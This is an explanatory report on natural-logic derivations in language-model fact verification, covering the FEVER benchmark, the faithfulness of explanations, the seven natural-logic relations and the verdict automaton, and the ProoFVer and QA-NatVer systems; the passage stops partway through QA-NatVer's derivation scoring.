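# Natural-logic proofs for fact verification with language models: can people check the verdicts?

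## What does a fact-verification system do, and what would make its verdict checkable?

Automated fact verification is a task in natural language processing, the field that builds programs to handle human language. A fact-verification system takes a statement (the claim), searches a body of text for relevant passages (the evidence), and gives a verdict that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or is not enough to settle it. Journalism is the best-known setting. Researchers have also built systems for scientific papers and health news, and for checking text generated by language models (programs trained on very large amounts of text) against the documents it should be based on.

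Most of these systems use a neural network to go directly from a claim and its evidence to a verdict, and nobody can tell from the network why it produced that verdict. Some also produce a derivation. They pair short phrases in the claim with short phrases in the evidence and label each pair with a logical relation, and a fixed rule turns the labels into the verdict. The relations come from natural logic, a family of logics that work on the words of ordinary sentences without first translating them into formulas. The appeal is that a person who doubts the verdict could go through the labeled pairs and find the step that went wrong. How well this works in practice depends partly on what checking a verdict means, which depends on what the task requires.

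### From claim to verdict

To support the claim that the 1992 Rodney King riots happened in "the most populous county in the USA", a system needs two sentences from two Wikipedia pages. One places the riots in Los Angeles County, and the other gives this county as the most populous in the country. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) compared the entries of 23 teams in a competition on claims like this one. Most teams first selected documents, then selected sentences within them, and finally classified the claim against those sentences.

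The classifying stage closely resembles natural language inference, in which a program receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must output whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. If the evidence is the premise and the claim is the hypothesis, these three answers correspond to the three verdicts. But in fact verification the system has to find the premise instead of receiving it as input, and the claim may give little help. In *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) give the example "Fiji's largest island is Kauai", which doesn't mention Hawaii but is refuted by a sentence about Kauai as the oldest Hawaiian island.

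### FEVER and its scores

Thorne and colleagues introduced the benchmark FEVER, short for Fact Extraction and VERification. *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (Bekoulis, Papagiannopoulou and Deligiannis, 2020) calls it the most studied dataset for the task. Annotators took sentences from the introductions of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages and wrote claims that each carried a single fact. They then altered the claims by paraphrasing them, negating them, making them more general or more specific, or swapping in a similar or dissimilar entity or relation. Thorne and colleagues based these alterations on the operators of natural logic, the same relations that label the pairs in a derivation. FEVER therefore suits derivation-writing systems unusually well, and a good score on it is weaker evidence about claims that weren't written for a benchmark.

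In a separate round, annotators gave each of the 185,445 claims a verdict and recorded the sentences that justified it. Researchers usually train on 145,449 of the claims and compare systems on a development set of 19,998, with another 19,998 in a hidden test set. The development and test sets have equal numbers of each verdict, so random guesses are right a third of the time.

Label accuracy is the share of claims that get the right verdict. The stricter FEVER score counts a correct "supported" or "refuted" verdict only if the system also returns at least one complete set of evidence sentences. A correct "not enough information" verdict needs no evidence. The two scores can differ widely. The first baseline on FEVER had a label accuracy of 50.91% but a FEVER score of only 31.87%, slightly less than a program would score by always answering "not enough information". The winner of the 2018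 competition had a label accuracy of 68.21% and a FEVER score of 64.21%.

The FEVER score makes verdicts checkable in a crude way, since a system gets no credit for a correct verdict based on the wrong page. But the score doesn't measure the reasoning, so a system that returns the right sentences and then classifies the claim correctly for an irrelevant reason still gets full credit.

Fact-verification models can get many verdicts right from the claim alone, although evidence makes them more accurate. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on FEVER claims without evidence, and it gave the right verdict 61.7% of the time. The annotators who wrote false claims had often used phrases such as "did not" and "failed to". In the training data, 83% of the occurrences of "did not" are in refuted claims. *Elastic weight consolidation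 for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports similar accuracy for another model, 61.50% from the claim alone, compared with 88.93% from the claim and evidence together.

Schuster and colleagues built Symmetric FEVER to test for this. Each claim appears once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that refutes it, so the verdict can't be predicted from the claim's wording alone. A leading system from the 2018 competition scored 81.8% on ordinary FEVER pairs and 58.7% on the new ones, where random guessing would score 50%.

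Other benchmarks differ from FEVER in their subjects or evidence. SciFact (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020, *Fact or Fiction*) has 1,409 expert-written scientific claims to check against 5,183 research abstracts. *CLIMATE-FEVER* (Diggelmann, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2020) has 1,535 climate claims from the internet, each with five Wikipedia sentences, and adds a "disputed" label for claims with both supporting and refuting evidence. PubHealth (Kotonya and Toni, 2020, *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims*) tests both verdicts and explanations on 11,832 health claims, each with an explanation by a journalist. HoVer tests whether a system can combine facts from several articles, whereas 87% of FEVER claims need only one Wikipedia page (*CFEVER*, 2024). FEVEROUS extends the evidence to tables.

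A model trained on FEVER can be much less accurate on real claims. Diggelmann and colleagues trained one that reached 77.69% label accuracy on FEVER but 38.78% on Climate-FEVER, excluding that dataset's disputed claims.

### What systems show besides the verdict

The simplest thing to show a user is the evidence, often with highlighting. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, uses the Rodney King claim as an example. A highlighter might mark "Rodney", "California" and "USA" as the words that weighed most in the verdict, but the reader still has to work out how they connect. A finer method links phrases between the claim and the evidence, such as "the most populous county in the USA" and "Los Angeles County". This provides part of a derivation, but each link has only a weight and doesn't specify the logical relation between the phrases.

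Other systems explain their verdicts in prose. Kotonya and Toni trained a model to write explanations by summarizing an article about each health claim. In *Tell Me Why* (2024), language models write free-text explanations for the same claims. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to output a verdict with an explanation, and rewarded explanations that led a weaker model to the right label. Language models can also write out step-by-step reasoning before they answer, which researchers call chain-of-thought. *ProoFVer* (Krishna, Riedel and Vlachos, 2021) lists rarer forms of explanation, including corrected versions of the claim and answers to questions about it.

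A derivation has a much stricter form than any of these. Krishna and colleagues' system produced the following derivation for the claim "Prague Castle feeds over 1.8 million visitors annually".

| Words in the claim | Words in the evidence | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Prague Castle | Prague Castle | same meaning |
| feeds | attracting | unrelated |
| over 1.8 million | over 1.8 million | same meaning |
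| visitors annually | visitors annually | same meaning |

The verdict is "not enough information" solely because of the second row, since a castle that attracts visitors may or may not feed them.

### Three questions inside "checkable"

For a reviewer, a verdict is checkable if its explanation lets them tell whether the verdict is right. When the explanation is a derivation, this involves three separate questions: whether the verdict follows from the derivation, whether each step is correct, and whether the derivation is why the model decided as it did.

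The easy part is checking whether the verdict follows from the proof. The rule is fixed, so a few lines of code can apply it, as can a patient person with a diagram. A free-text explanation has no such rule, so it can point towards "refuted" when the verdict is "supported", and it takes a careful reader to notice.

A reader has to understand the words to judge whether the steps are correct. Krishna and colleagues report one error involving the claim that the song "Hot Right Now" "is mistakenly attributed" to DJ Fresh. The evidence describes the song as a single by DJ Fresh, which refutes the claim. The system paired "is mistakenly attributed" with "is a single by", gave the pair a relation compatible with support, and concluded "supported". That verdict follows from the derivation but is wrong. A reader who looks at the middle pair will probably catch the mistake in seconds, which is the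 best case for derivations. Other pairs can be less clear. When Diggelmann and colleagues had people label whether a Wikipedia sentence supported or refuted a climate claim, agreement averaged only 0.334 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A derivation can isolate the judgement a reader has to make, but it cannot make a disputable judgement easier to agree on.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can easily be one without the other. Suppose a classifier like the one Schuster and colleagues trained, with no access to evidence, receives the claim "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers" and returns "refuted" because of the words "did not". Suppose the verdict is then presented with the explanation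 that, according to the evidence, Johnson played point guard for the Lakers for 13 seasons. The verdict is right and the explanation is relevant and convincing, but it is unfaithful because the classifier never received the evidence. A faithful explanation would cite the words "did not", but readers would not find it convincing.

Symmetric FEVER also pairs this claim with an invented sentence in which Johnson played only for the Giants. The correct verdict is now "supported", but the classifier still returns "refuted" because it uses only the claim.

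Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, argue that language models tend to give plausible explanations by default, because they learn from human writing and then from the ratings of people who reward answers that sound coherent. Krishna and colleagues describe their derivations as "faithful by construction", since the relations alone determine the verdict. Aly, Strong and Vlachos (2023), in *QA-NatVer*, likewise contrast derivations with highlights and summaries, which are not guaranteed to reflect the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a claim that a method is interpretable by design still has to be verified. Here, the choice of relations needs testing. The step from relations to verdict is transparent, but a neural network chose the relations, and it too may have relied on a cue such as "did not".

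Faithfulness matters less to a reviewer who has confirmed every pair and every relation, because if the rule is sound, the evidence then supports the verdict regardless of what happened inside the network. It matters more to a reviewer who skims the derivation or wants to use it to predict how the model will behave on the next claim.

An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would trust the outputs with highlighted words and doubt the rest, so they would get better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, even though the highlights reveal nothing about how the model works.

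(The word "faithful" has a second use in this literature. In *FaithLens*, a claim is faithful if the document bears it out, which has nothing to do with how a model reached its verdict. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that researchers often confuse the two.)

### The limits of the evidence

Even a perfect derivation shows only what the retrieved evidence implies, not whether the evidence is true or whether the search found everything relevant. Under the FEVER guidelines, annotators had to set aside their own knowledge of the world. Given only a sentence that describes Shakira as a Colombian singer, they were to label "Shakira is Canadian" as "not enough information", because a person can hold two citizenships.

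Evidence also goes out of date. Schuster and colleagues give the example of a claim that the tennis player Simona Halep had never won a Wimbledon title, which was true until July 2019. A derivation of that claim from an older copy of her Wikipedia page would still be valid, even though the claim is now false.

A derivation that ends in "not enough information" can be correct at every step and still give a reader the wrong idea of what Wikipedia contains, if relevant evidence was never found. After the 2018 FEVER competition, volunteers rechecked 618 claims using sentences that the competing systems had retrieved, and 87 claims marked "not enough information" turned out to be supported or refuted. The organisers had deliberately favoured claims that many systems got wrong, so the rate across FEVER as a whole is presumably lower.

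Sources can also conflict. Wadden and colleagues ran their system on a claim that patients with coronavirus had responded well to the drug combination lopinavir/ritonavir. It retrieved one abstract that reported a significant drop in viral load after treatment and another that reported the treatment had failed. One can argue soundly for "supported" from the first abstract and for "refuted" from the second, and a reader who sees only one of these arguments can't tell from it that the other exists.

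## What do the natural-logic operators mean, and how do they add up to a verdict?

The Prague Castle derivation used only two of natural logic's seven relations, "same meaning" and "unrelated". Each relation describes how two sets overlap, and a table shows what follows when any two are applied in succession. The rule that turns a derivation into a verdict is a compressed form of that table.

### From monotonicity to NaturalLI

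If some crows talk, then some birds talk, because every crow is a bird. People can draw this conclusion just by comparing the words, and Aristotle's syllogisms covered many inferences of this kind. The linguist George Lakoff called the approach "natural logic" in 1970. In the 1980s and early 1990s, Johan van Benthem and Víctor Sánchez Valencia gave it a precise form, the monotonicity calculus. *Interleaving Logic and Counting* (van Benthem and Icard, 2025) still treats this calculus as a module of natural reasoning.

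In *Learning Open Domain Knowledge from Text*, Angeli (2016) explains the calculus in terms of functions. The frame "some … talk" is a function that takes a set, such as the set of crows, and returns true or false. Sets are ordered by inclusion, and truth values are ordered by counting false as less than true. A function f is monotone when x ⊆ y guarantees f(x) ≤ f(y), which here means that if f(x) is true, so is f(y). So in a monotone frame like "some … talk", replacing the word in the blank with a more general one never turns a true sentence into a false one. "No … talk" works the other way round, so if no birds talk, no crows talk.

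The calculus can't handle words that exclude each other, so it can't derive "Stimpy is not a poodle" from "Stimpy is a cat". In 2009, MacCartney and Manning's *An extended model of natural logic* added relations of exclusion and set out the theory behind NatLog, a program they had been developing since 2007. They wanted a middle way between translating sentences into first-order logic and comparing their wording. One earlier program that used first-order logic found a proof for less than 4% of the problems in a public test. Programs that compared wording were more successful, but they could easily miss the difference between "every" and "some".

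NatLog was accurate on problems its logic covered. On the single-premise problems in FraCaS, a test suite of inference problems sorted by type, it got 70% right overall and all but one right in the section on quantifiers (words like "every" and "no"). It got 59% right on RTE3, which has longer, more natural text and only two possible answers. Much of that text required paraphrase or reasoning about time, which NatLog could not handle.

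MacCartney and Manning had no formal guarantee that their method was sound, meaning that it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Icard (2012), in *Inclusion and Exclusion in Natural Language*, turned the relations into a formal calculus and proved it sound. The proof doesn't cover a program's choice of relation for a particular pair of words, so a derivation can still go wrong at that step.

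*NaturalLI* (Angeli and Manning, 2014) used the relations to search a database of 270 million known facts. Given a query such as "no carnivores eat animals", the program changed the sentence step by step until it reached a fact in the database, such as "the cat ate a mouse". The relations along the way determined whether the fact proved or disproved the query. In a test of common-sense knowledge, the program recovered 49% of the true statements, compared with 12% when each statement was looked up directly, and 91% of the statements it accepted were true. Fact-verification systems later adopted NaturalLI's rule for turning relations into one of three answers, and renamed the answers as verdicts.

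### The seven relations

Two sets x and y divide a universe U into four regions: in both sets, only in x, only in y, and in neither. Each region is either empty or not, which makes 16 combinations. In nine of these, x or y is empty or contains everything. MacCartney and Manning exclude these nine because expressions that apply to nothing, like "round square cupola", or to everything, like "exists", don't divide things into useful groups. The other seven combinations are the relations of natural logic. In the table, x is the set for the evidence span and y is the set for the claim span.

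| Relation | Definition | Evidence | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | x = y | couch | sofa |
| Forward entailment | x ⊂ y | crow | bird |
| Reverse entailment | x ⊃ y | European | French |
| Negation | x ∩ y = ∅ and x ∪ y = U | human | nonhuman |
| Alternation | x ∩ y = ∅ and x ∪ y ≠ U | cat | dog |
| Cover | x ∩ y ≠ ∅ and x ∪ y = U | animal | nonhuman |
| Independence | all other cases | hungry | hippo |

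Negation and alternation both relate terms that exclude each other. "Human" and "nonhuman" are a negation because everything is one or the other. "Cat" and "dog" are an alternation because some things, such as horses, are neither. Most opposites, such as "hot" and "cold", are also alternations because there is something in between. Cover relates terms that overlap and together include everything. For example, a horse is both "animal" and "nonhuman", and everything is at least one of the two.

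A name can be treated as a set with one member, so "JFK" and "FDR" are in alternation. A whole sentence can be treated as the set of possible situations in which it is true. Two sentences are then in alternation if no situation makes both true but some situation makes both false. The relation of the evidence to the whole claim determines the verdict. The evidence supports the claim if the relation is equivalence or forward entailment, and refutes it if the relation is negation or alternation. Under the other three relations, the evidence does not settle whether the claim is true.

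Some phrases in the claim or the evidence have no counterpart in the other. Dropping a detail, as in going from "red car" to "car", is forward entailment, and adding one is reverse entailment. Adding or dropping "not" is negation. Some words need their own rules. Dropping "former" from "former student" gives alternation, because a former student is not a student, while dropping "alleged" from "alleged spy" gives independence, because an alleged spy may or may not be a spy. MacCartney and Manning give similar rules for verbs. "He managed to escape" is equivalent to "he escaped", and "he refused to fight" is in alternation with "he fought".

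### Which way to read them

In this report, forward entailment always means that the evidence span entails the claim span. Papers work in different directions, so the same word can mean opposite things. MacCartney and Manning go from premise to hypothesis, or from evidence to claim, so an "insertion" adds a phrase to the hypothesis and is normally reverse entailment. Krishna and colleagues start with the claim and swap in spans from the evidence. Their "insertion" adds a phrase from the evidence, which makes the claim more specific, and they label it forward entailment. The labels agree after accounting for direction, but someone reading both papers could easily think they conflict. Angeli and Manning's search also runs backwards, from the query to the known fact.

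Getting the direction of a relation wrong can change the verdict only for the two entailments, because the other five relations are symmetric. For example, evidence that something is a crow supports the claim that it is a bird, but evidence that it is a bird doesn't settle whether it is a crow.

The definitions also vary. Angeli requires only that two sets have nothing in common for alternation, so every negation is also an alternation. MacCartney and Manning assign exactly one relation to each pair of sets.

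### Joining two relations

If a relation R holds between x and y, and a relation S holds between y and z, then the join of R and S holds between x and z. MacCartney and Manning define the join as the set of all pairs (x, z) for which some y exists with (x, y) in R and (y, z) in S.

Some joins give a definite answer. For example, alternation followed by negation gives forward entailment. "Fish" and "human" are in alternation because they exclude each other, and "nonhuman" is the negation of "human", so every fish is nonhuman.

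Joining two alternations doesn't determine a single relation. Cats exclude dogs, and dogs exclude both horses and Siamese cats, but cats exclude horses and include Siamese cats. Of the 49 possible joins, 32 give a single relation and 17 leave several possibilities. Independence is among the possibilities in all 17, so NatLog treats each as independence. MacCartney and Manning argue that this is safe because further joining can never make such a result more informative.

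Information disappears quickly in a chain of joins. When MacCartney and Manning drew relations at random, they reached a result compatible with all seven relations after an average of five joins. A derivation made up mostly of equivalences avoids this, since joining a relation with equivalence leaves that relation unchanged.

### Projection: what "not", "no" and "every" do

The relation between two words can differ from the relation between the sentences that contain them. "Carp" entails "fish", but "no" reverses the direction, so "no fish talk" entails "no carp talk". Projection converts the relation between the words into the relation between the sentences, and the result depends on the surrounding words. Equivalence and independence always stay the same under projection. MacCartney and Manning work out the following conversions, among others.

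| Relation between the words | Under "not" | Under "no", or in the subject of "every" | In the predicate of "every" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward entailment | reverse entailment | reverse entailment | forward entailment |
| Reverse entailment | forward entailment | forward entailment | reverse entailment |
| Negation | negation | alternation | alternation |
| Alternation | cover | independence | alternation |
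| Cover | alternation | alternation | independence |

"Everyone was early" and "everyone was late" exclude each other, just as "early" and "late" do. But when the words that exclude each other are in the subject of "every", the sentences can both be true. Angeli points out that without adjusting for this, "every cat has a tail" would contradict "every dog has a tail". The original NaturalLI paper used a simpler conversion table, and Angeli and Manning acknowledged that its assumptions about how exclusion carries over were too optimistic.

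When one of these words is inside the scope of another, the conversions apply one after the other. "Pants" entails "clothes". "Without" reverses the entailment, and "nobody" reverses it again, so "nobody can enter without pants" entails "nobody can enter without clothes".

Projection can also change how a number should be read. *TABVER* (Aly and Vlachos, 2024) extends natural logic to evidence in tables and normally treats "2 goals" and "5 goals" as exclusive. But in "everybody who scored 2 goals received a bonus", "2" means "at least 2", so everybody who scored 5 received a bonus too.

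### Deriving the automaton

One way to get a verdict is to project every relation in the derivation, join them in order, and look up what the final relation means for the claim. Angeli and Manning found a shortcut. They sorted the seven relations into three groups by what each means for the answer: equivalence and forward entailment; negation and alternation; and reverse entailment, cover and independence. They then showed that the current group and the next relation are enough to determine the next group. The procedure is therefore a finite-state automaton, which is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them according to its next input. For fact verification, the three states are "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information", and the automaton starts in "supported".

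MacCartney and Manning's join table confirms that, from "supported", the next operator leads to the same group whether the relation so far is equivalence or forward entailment. Joining equivalence with any relation gives that relation. Joining forward entailment with equivalence or forward entailment gives forward entailment, and joining it with negation or alternation gives alternation. Its joins with the other three relations are indefinite and count as independence.

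The same is true of "refuted", where the relation so far is negation or alternation:

| Next operator | Joined to negation | Joined to alternation | New state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | negation | alternation | refuted |
| Forward entailment | cover | indefinite | not enough information |
| Reverse entailment | alternation | alternation | refuted |
| Negation | equivalence | forward entailment | supported |
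| Alternation | reverse entailment | indefinite | not enough information |
| Cover | forward entailment | forward entailment | supported |
| Independence | independence | indefinite | not enough information |

For example, suppose the evidence shows that Rex is not a dog. Then Rex is not a poodle either, which is why reverse entailment stays in "refuted". But Rex may or may not be an animal (forward entailment), and may or may not be a cat (alternation).

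From "not enough information", every join gives reverse entailment, cover, independence or an indefinite result. The automaton can therefore never leave this state.

All of this matches the automaton in NaturalLI's published figure, where negation and cover both lead from "refuted" back to "supported". Later fact-verification systems don't use cover, so in those systems only negation does this.

### Three derivations

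In an example from Krishna and colleagues, the claim describes a work as a short story and the evidence describes it as a novel. The derivation has three pairs, with the operators equivalence, alternation and equivalence. The automaton starts in "supported" and stays there after the first pair. The alternation between "novel" and "short story" moves it to "refuted", and the last equivalence leaves it there. If the evidence had contained "is not a short story", the operator would have been negation and the verdict would have been the same. The two operators have different effects only when the automaton is already in "refuted", where negation returns it to "supported" and alternation doesn't.

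A double negation uses that route. Angeli proves that if Spock is logical, then he is not very illogical:

| Sentence | Operator | State |
|---|---|---|
| Spock is logical | | supported |
| Spock is illogical | negation | refuted |
| Spock is very illogical | reverse entailment | refuted |
| Spock is not very illogical | negation | supported |

The states in the middle rows are verdicts on the intermediate sentences, so a reader can check each one separately. For example, the evidence does refute "Spock is very illogical".

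The Prague Castle derivation has the operators equivalence, independence, equivalence and equivalence. The automaton moves to "not enough information" at the second pair, "attracting" and "feeds", and the two exact matches that follow can't change that. The verdict would be the same wherever the independence operator appeared. So if a system wrongly labels even one pair as independent, the verdict will be "not enough information", even when the evidence supports or refutes the claim.

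NaturalLI itself had a less strict option. When a step should have led to the unknown state, Angeli and Manning let the search stay in its current state, but with lower confidence in the answer. This lets the program tolerate a doubtful step, but the result is no longer a strict proof.

### What the shortcut loses

Angeli and Manning describe the reduction from seven relations to three states as lossless, which is correct for the verdict, but the reduction discards the reason for the verdict. If the evidence says only that an animal is a bird and the claim is that it's a crow, the evidence partly supports the claim. If the evidence says only that an animal is hungry and the claim is that it's a hippo, the evidence is no help. Both cases end in "not enough information", and a reader has to go back to the operators to tell them apart. The reader also has to be careful with any operators that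 come after the automaton enters this state, because they have no effect on the verdict and could all be wrong without changing it.

The order of the steps can affect the verdict. Krishna and colleagues' system goes through the claim from left to right. Suppose the evidence is "the book is a novel", the claim is "the book is a funny short story", and a derivation handles "funny" separately. Nothing in the evidence matches "funny", so the first operator after the opening equivalences is reverse entailment, which moves the automaton to "not enough information". It can't leave that state, so the later alternation between "novel" and "short story" doesn't change the verdict. If the derivation had handled the noun first, the automaton would have moved to "refuted", the right verdict, and stayed there when "funny" was added. Pairing "a novel" with "a funny short story" in one step would also give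 the right verdict.

Angeli and Manning's search also goes from left to right, and they accept "rare search errors" in return for speed. MacCartney and Manning report that different orders typically lead to the same result, or at worst to a less informative one. So the likely error is a claim wrongly marked "not enough information", rather than a false claim marked "supported".

For some pairs of sentences, no order of edits gives the right verdict. MacCartney and Manning note that their method can't handle De Morgan's laws for quantifiers, such as the step from "not every witness lied" to "some witnesses didn't lie", even though the two sentences mean the same. Removing the first "not" takes the automaton to "refuted". Changing "every" to "some" is then forward entailment, which leads to "not enough information". Adding the second "not" before changing "every" doesn't help, because its negation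 becomes alternation inside the predicate of "every", which also leads to "not enough information". Starting by changing "every" or adding the second "not" leads there immediately.

### Why later systems drop cover

Krishna and colleagues replace cover with independence because cover applies very rarely. Their example of cover is the pair "not a novel" and "fiction", which together include everything, since every novel is fiction. Aly and Vlachos make the same replacement for the same reason. Angeli keeps cover but also finds that natural pairs of words almost never have this relation, and that most examples are "a bit contrived".

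But projection can produce cover from ordinary words. For example, the earlier evidence "the book is a novel" supports the claim "the book is not a short story". The proof runs from left to right, so "not" comes first and moves the automaton to "refuted". "Novel" and "short story" are in alternation, but "not" converts alternation into cover, which moves the automaton back to "supported". A system that replaces cover with independence ends in "not enough information". So does a system that keeps cover but skips projection, because alternation also leads from "refuted" to "not enough information".

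A system can get around this without the cover operator in two ways. It can pair "a novel" with "not a short story" in a single step, which is forward entailment, and every step of the derivation is then correct. Or it can label "novel" and "short story" as negation. The automaton then returns to "supported", which is the right verdict, but the label is false because a poem is neither a novel nor a short story. A reviewer who checked that pair carefully would find a mistake in the derivation of a correct verdict.

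## How does a language model write a natural-logic derivation?

Before the automaton can produce a verdict, a system has to divide the claim into spans, find the evidence span relevant to each one, and choose an operator for every pair. Three systems do this with language models, each needing far less training data than the one before. Andreas Vlachos, a computer scientist at Cambridge, co-wrote the papers on all three. ProoFVer, the earliest, is a single model that was trained on about 145,000 examples to write whole derivations. QA-NatVer (2023) learned from 32 examples, because it turns the choice of operator into a series of yes/no questions. Zero-NatVer (2024) needs no examples. It prompts a general-purpose language model, which means giving it instructions in ordinary words.

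### ProoFVer: one model writes everything

Krishna and colleagues built ProoFVer from BART, a language model that reads one text and writes another. Its input is the claim followed by five evidence sentences from a separate search program. Its output is a series of triples, each with a claim span in braces, an evidence span in square brackets, and a symbol for the operator. For example, the second triple for the Prague Castle claim is {feeds} [attracting] #, where # stands for independence.

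BART writes one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). Left alone, it could skip part of the claim or quote evidence that doesn't exist. Krishna and colleagues prevent this with constrained decoding, which limits the tokens that BART can write next. The brackets determine which limit applies:

- After an opening brace, BART can only copy the claim, word by word, starting where the previous triple stopped.
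- After an opening square bracket, it can start at any word of the evidence, but then has to continue with the words that follow it there.
- After a closing square bracket, it can only write an operator.

The derivation ends when BART reaches the last word of the claim. Every derivation therefore covers the whole claim in order and quotes the evidence exactly. But the constraints don't guarantee that the evidence span or the operator is correct.

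BART can also choose spans of up to seven words and take evidence spans from different sentences in any order. Krishna and colleagues tested three versions with less freedom, and all three were less accurate. One could use only the parts of the evidence that a separate program had matched to the claim. Another received the claim spans in advance, with five candidate evidence spans for each. The third wrote a separate derivation for each evidence sentence and took a majority vote on the verdict.

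### Where the training derivations came from

FEVER's training claims have verdicts, and most have evidence, but none have derivations. Writing 145,449 derivations by hand would have taken far too long, so Krishna and colleagues generated them automatically.

A program first split each claim into short phrases. A word aligner then matched the words of each phrase with words in each evidence sentence. The matching words and any words between them became the evidence span. If several sentences had a match, the span came from the closest match. If no match was close enough, the claim phrase became a deletion, with no evidence span. When the evidence followed a link from one Wikipedia page to another, the derivation also had to include an insertion, a triple with no claim span, to bring in the linked phrase.

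Simple rules and three existing databases supplied most of the operators. The Paraphrase Database lists phrases with similar meanings and the entailment relation between them. WordNet is a dictionary organized by meaning, and Wikidata contains facts about people, places and other entities.

| Pair | Operator |
|---|---|
| Identical wording | equivalence |
| Identical except for a negation word | negation |
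| Two names for the same entity in Wikidata | equivalence |
| An entity and a broader category, up to three links apart in Wikidata | forward or reverse entailment, depending on which is in the evidence |
| Two entities in the same category, such as the films *Rashomon* and *Inception* | alternation |
| Connected entities that fit none of these patterns | independence |

Krishna and colleagues also chose operators by hand for the 500 most common Wikidata relations. One of these is "genre", which connects Kafka's *The Trial* to "novel". If the evidence has "novel" where the claim has "*The Trial*", the operator is reverse entailment, because many novels are not *The Trial*. Some rules were cruder. For example, the list of negation words included a published list of words with negative sentiment, which covers much more than words like "not" and "never".

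The rules left some pairs without an operator. A derivation with one gap has six possible completions, one for each operator, and a derivation with two gaps has 36. Krishna and colleagues ran the automaton on every completion and kept only those that ended in the verdict FEVER's annotators had given. In one of their examples, the claim is supported and the known operators are all equivalence or forward entailment. Only equivalence or forward entailment can fill the gap, because any other operator takes the automaton out of "supported" and the remaining steps don't bring it back.

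This filter usually left two completions, both with the right verdict. To choose between them, Krishna and colleagues used FEVER's annotation logs, which record how each annotator altered a Wikipedia sentence to make the claim. They matched each kind of alteration to an operator. For example, if the annotator had swapped in a different detail and the claim was refuted, they assigned alternation to the swapped phrase. For the 2.55% of claims where no completion passed both filters, they chose the operators themselves.

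When Krishna and colleagues left out the logs and picked arbitrarily between the surviving completions, label accuracy on the development set fell from 80.23% to 58.29%. A classifier that predicted the alterations recovered nearly all of this loss, but it had to be trained on the logs of 60,000 claims. Few other datasets have such logs, because most claims in real fact-checking were not made by altering a known sentence.

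### QA-NatVer: one question per operator

ProoFVer is also hard to adapt to other languages, because most have nothing comparable to the databases it relies on. Without all this data, it does barely better than guessing, as Aly and colleagues found when they trained it on 32 claims. They designed QA-NatVer to learn from a set that small. They wrote derivations by hand for 68 FEVER claims. These derivations contain 354 operators, about half of them equivalence. Each training run normally used a random 32 of the claims.

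QA-NatVer relies on instruction-tuned language models, which have had extra training on many tasks phrased as instructions or questions. A model like this may never have encountered natural logic, but it can probably judge whether one phrase is a paraphrase of another. Aly and colleagues therefore wrote yes/no questions for each operator. If the evidence says "in New Orleans" and the claim says "in New Jersey", the questions include these:

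| Operator | Question |
|---|---|
| Equivalence | Is "in New Jersey" a paraphrase of "in New Orleans"? |
| Forward entailment | Given the premise "in New Orleans", does the hypothesis "in New Jersey" hold? |
| Reverse entailment | Does "in New Jersey" entail "in New Orleans"? |
| Negation | Is the phrase "in New Jersey" a negation of "in New Orleans"? |
| Alternation | Does "in New Jersey" exclude "in New Orleans"? |

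An operator can have several differently worded questions, and the system averages the model's answers to them. For a claim span c, an evidence span e and the set of questions T for one operator, the score of an answer a ("yes" or "no") is

QA(a | c, e, T) = (1/|T|) Σ log p(a | c, e, t),

where the sum runs over the questions t in T, and p is the probability that the model gives to that answer. The operator is a candidate if "yes" scores higher than "no". If there are several candidates, the one with the most probable "yes" wins. Independence has no question of its own, and the system chooses it when every answer is "no".

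The training questions came from the hand-written derivations. For each pair of spans, the correct operator gave a question with the answer "yes", and a randomly chosen wrong operator gave one with the answer "no". At test time there are about four wrong operators for every right one, but training often failed when Aly and colleagues used that ratio.

Splitting up the work also made QA-NatVer faster. The average question has 20 tokens, while ProoFVer's average input has 195. QA-NatVer processed FEVER's development set in 89 minutes, compared with 185 for ProoFVer on the same hardware. But the model has to choose each operator based on only two short phrases, without the rest of the claim or the evidence.

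### Choosing among many derivations

Two phrases sometimes contain too little information to show how they are related. In an example from Aly and colleagues, the claim contains the phrase "was incapable of writing", and the evidence contains "She also wrote four books". If a system splits the claim phrase in two, it pairs "was incapable" with "She also wrote four", and "of writing" with "books". Neither pair has a clear relation, but the whole phrase is plainly a negation of the evidence.

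QA-NatVer handles this by trying spans of several lengths. It starts with short spans, as ProoFVer's training data did, and then also joins up to four neighbouring spans into longer ones. A claim with l short spans gives at most 4l − 6 spans in total. The number of ways to cover the claim with them, and so the number of possible derivations, is

C(l) = C(l − 1) + C(l − 2) + C(l − 3) + C(l − 4),

where C(0) = 1 and C is zero for negative numbers. A claim with eight short spans has 26 spans of all lengths and 108 possible derivations. The model only has to judge each of the 26 spans once, because different derivations share them.

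Every derivation then gets a score with two parts. The first is the average probability of its operators:

s_p = (1/n) Σ QA(yes | cᵢ, eᵢ, Tᵢ),

where n is the number of pairs, and Tᵢ is the set of questions for the operator of pair i. Independence counts as 0.5 in this average, because no question measures it directly. (The published definition of QA uses logarithms, which are never positive for probabilities. A value of 0.5 only makes sense on a scale from 0 to 1, so s_p is best read as an average of ordinary probabilities.)

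The second part is the verdict score:

s_v = QA(y | c, E, T_v).

Here c is the whole claim, E is all the evidence, and y is the verdict the automaton reaches from this derivation. T_v is a set of questions that ask for the verdict directly, so the score is the probability the model would give to y without any derivation. The system picks the derivation with the highest s_p + s_v.

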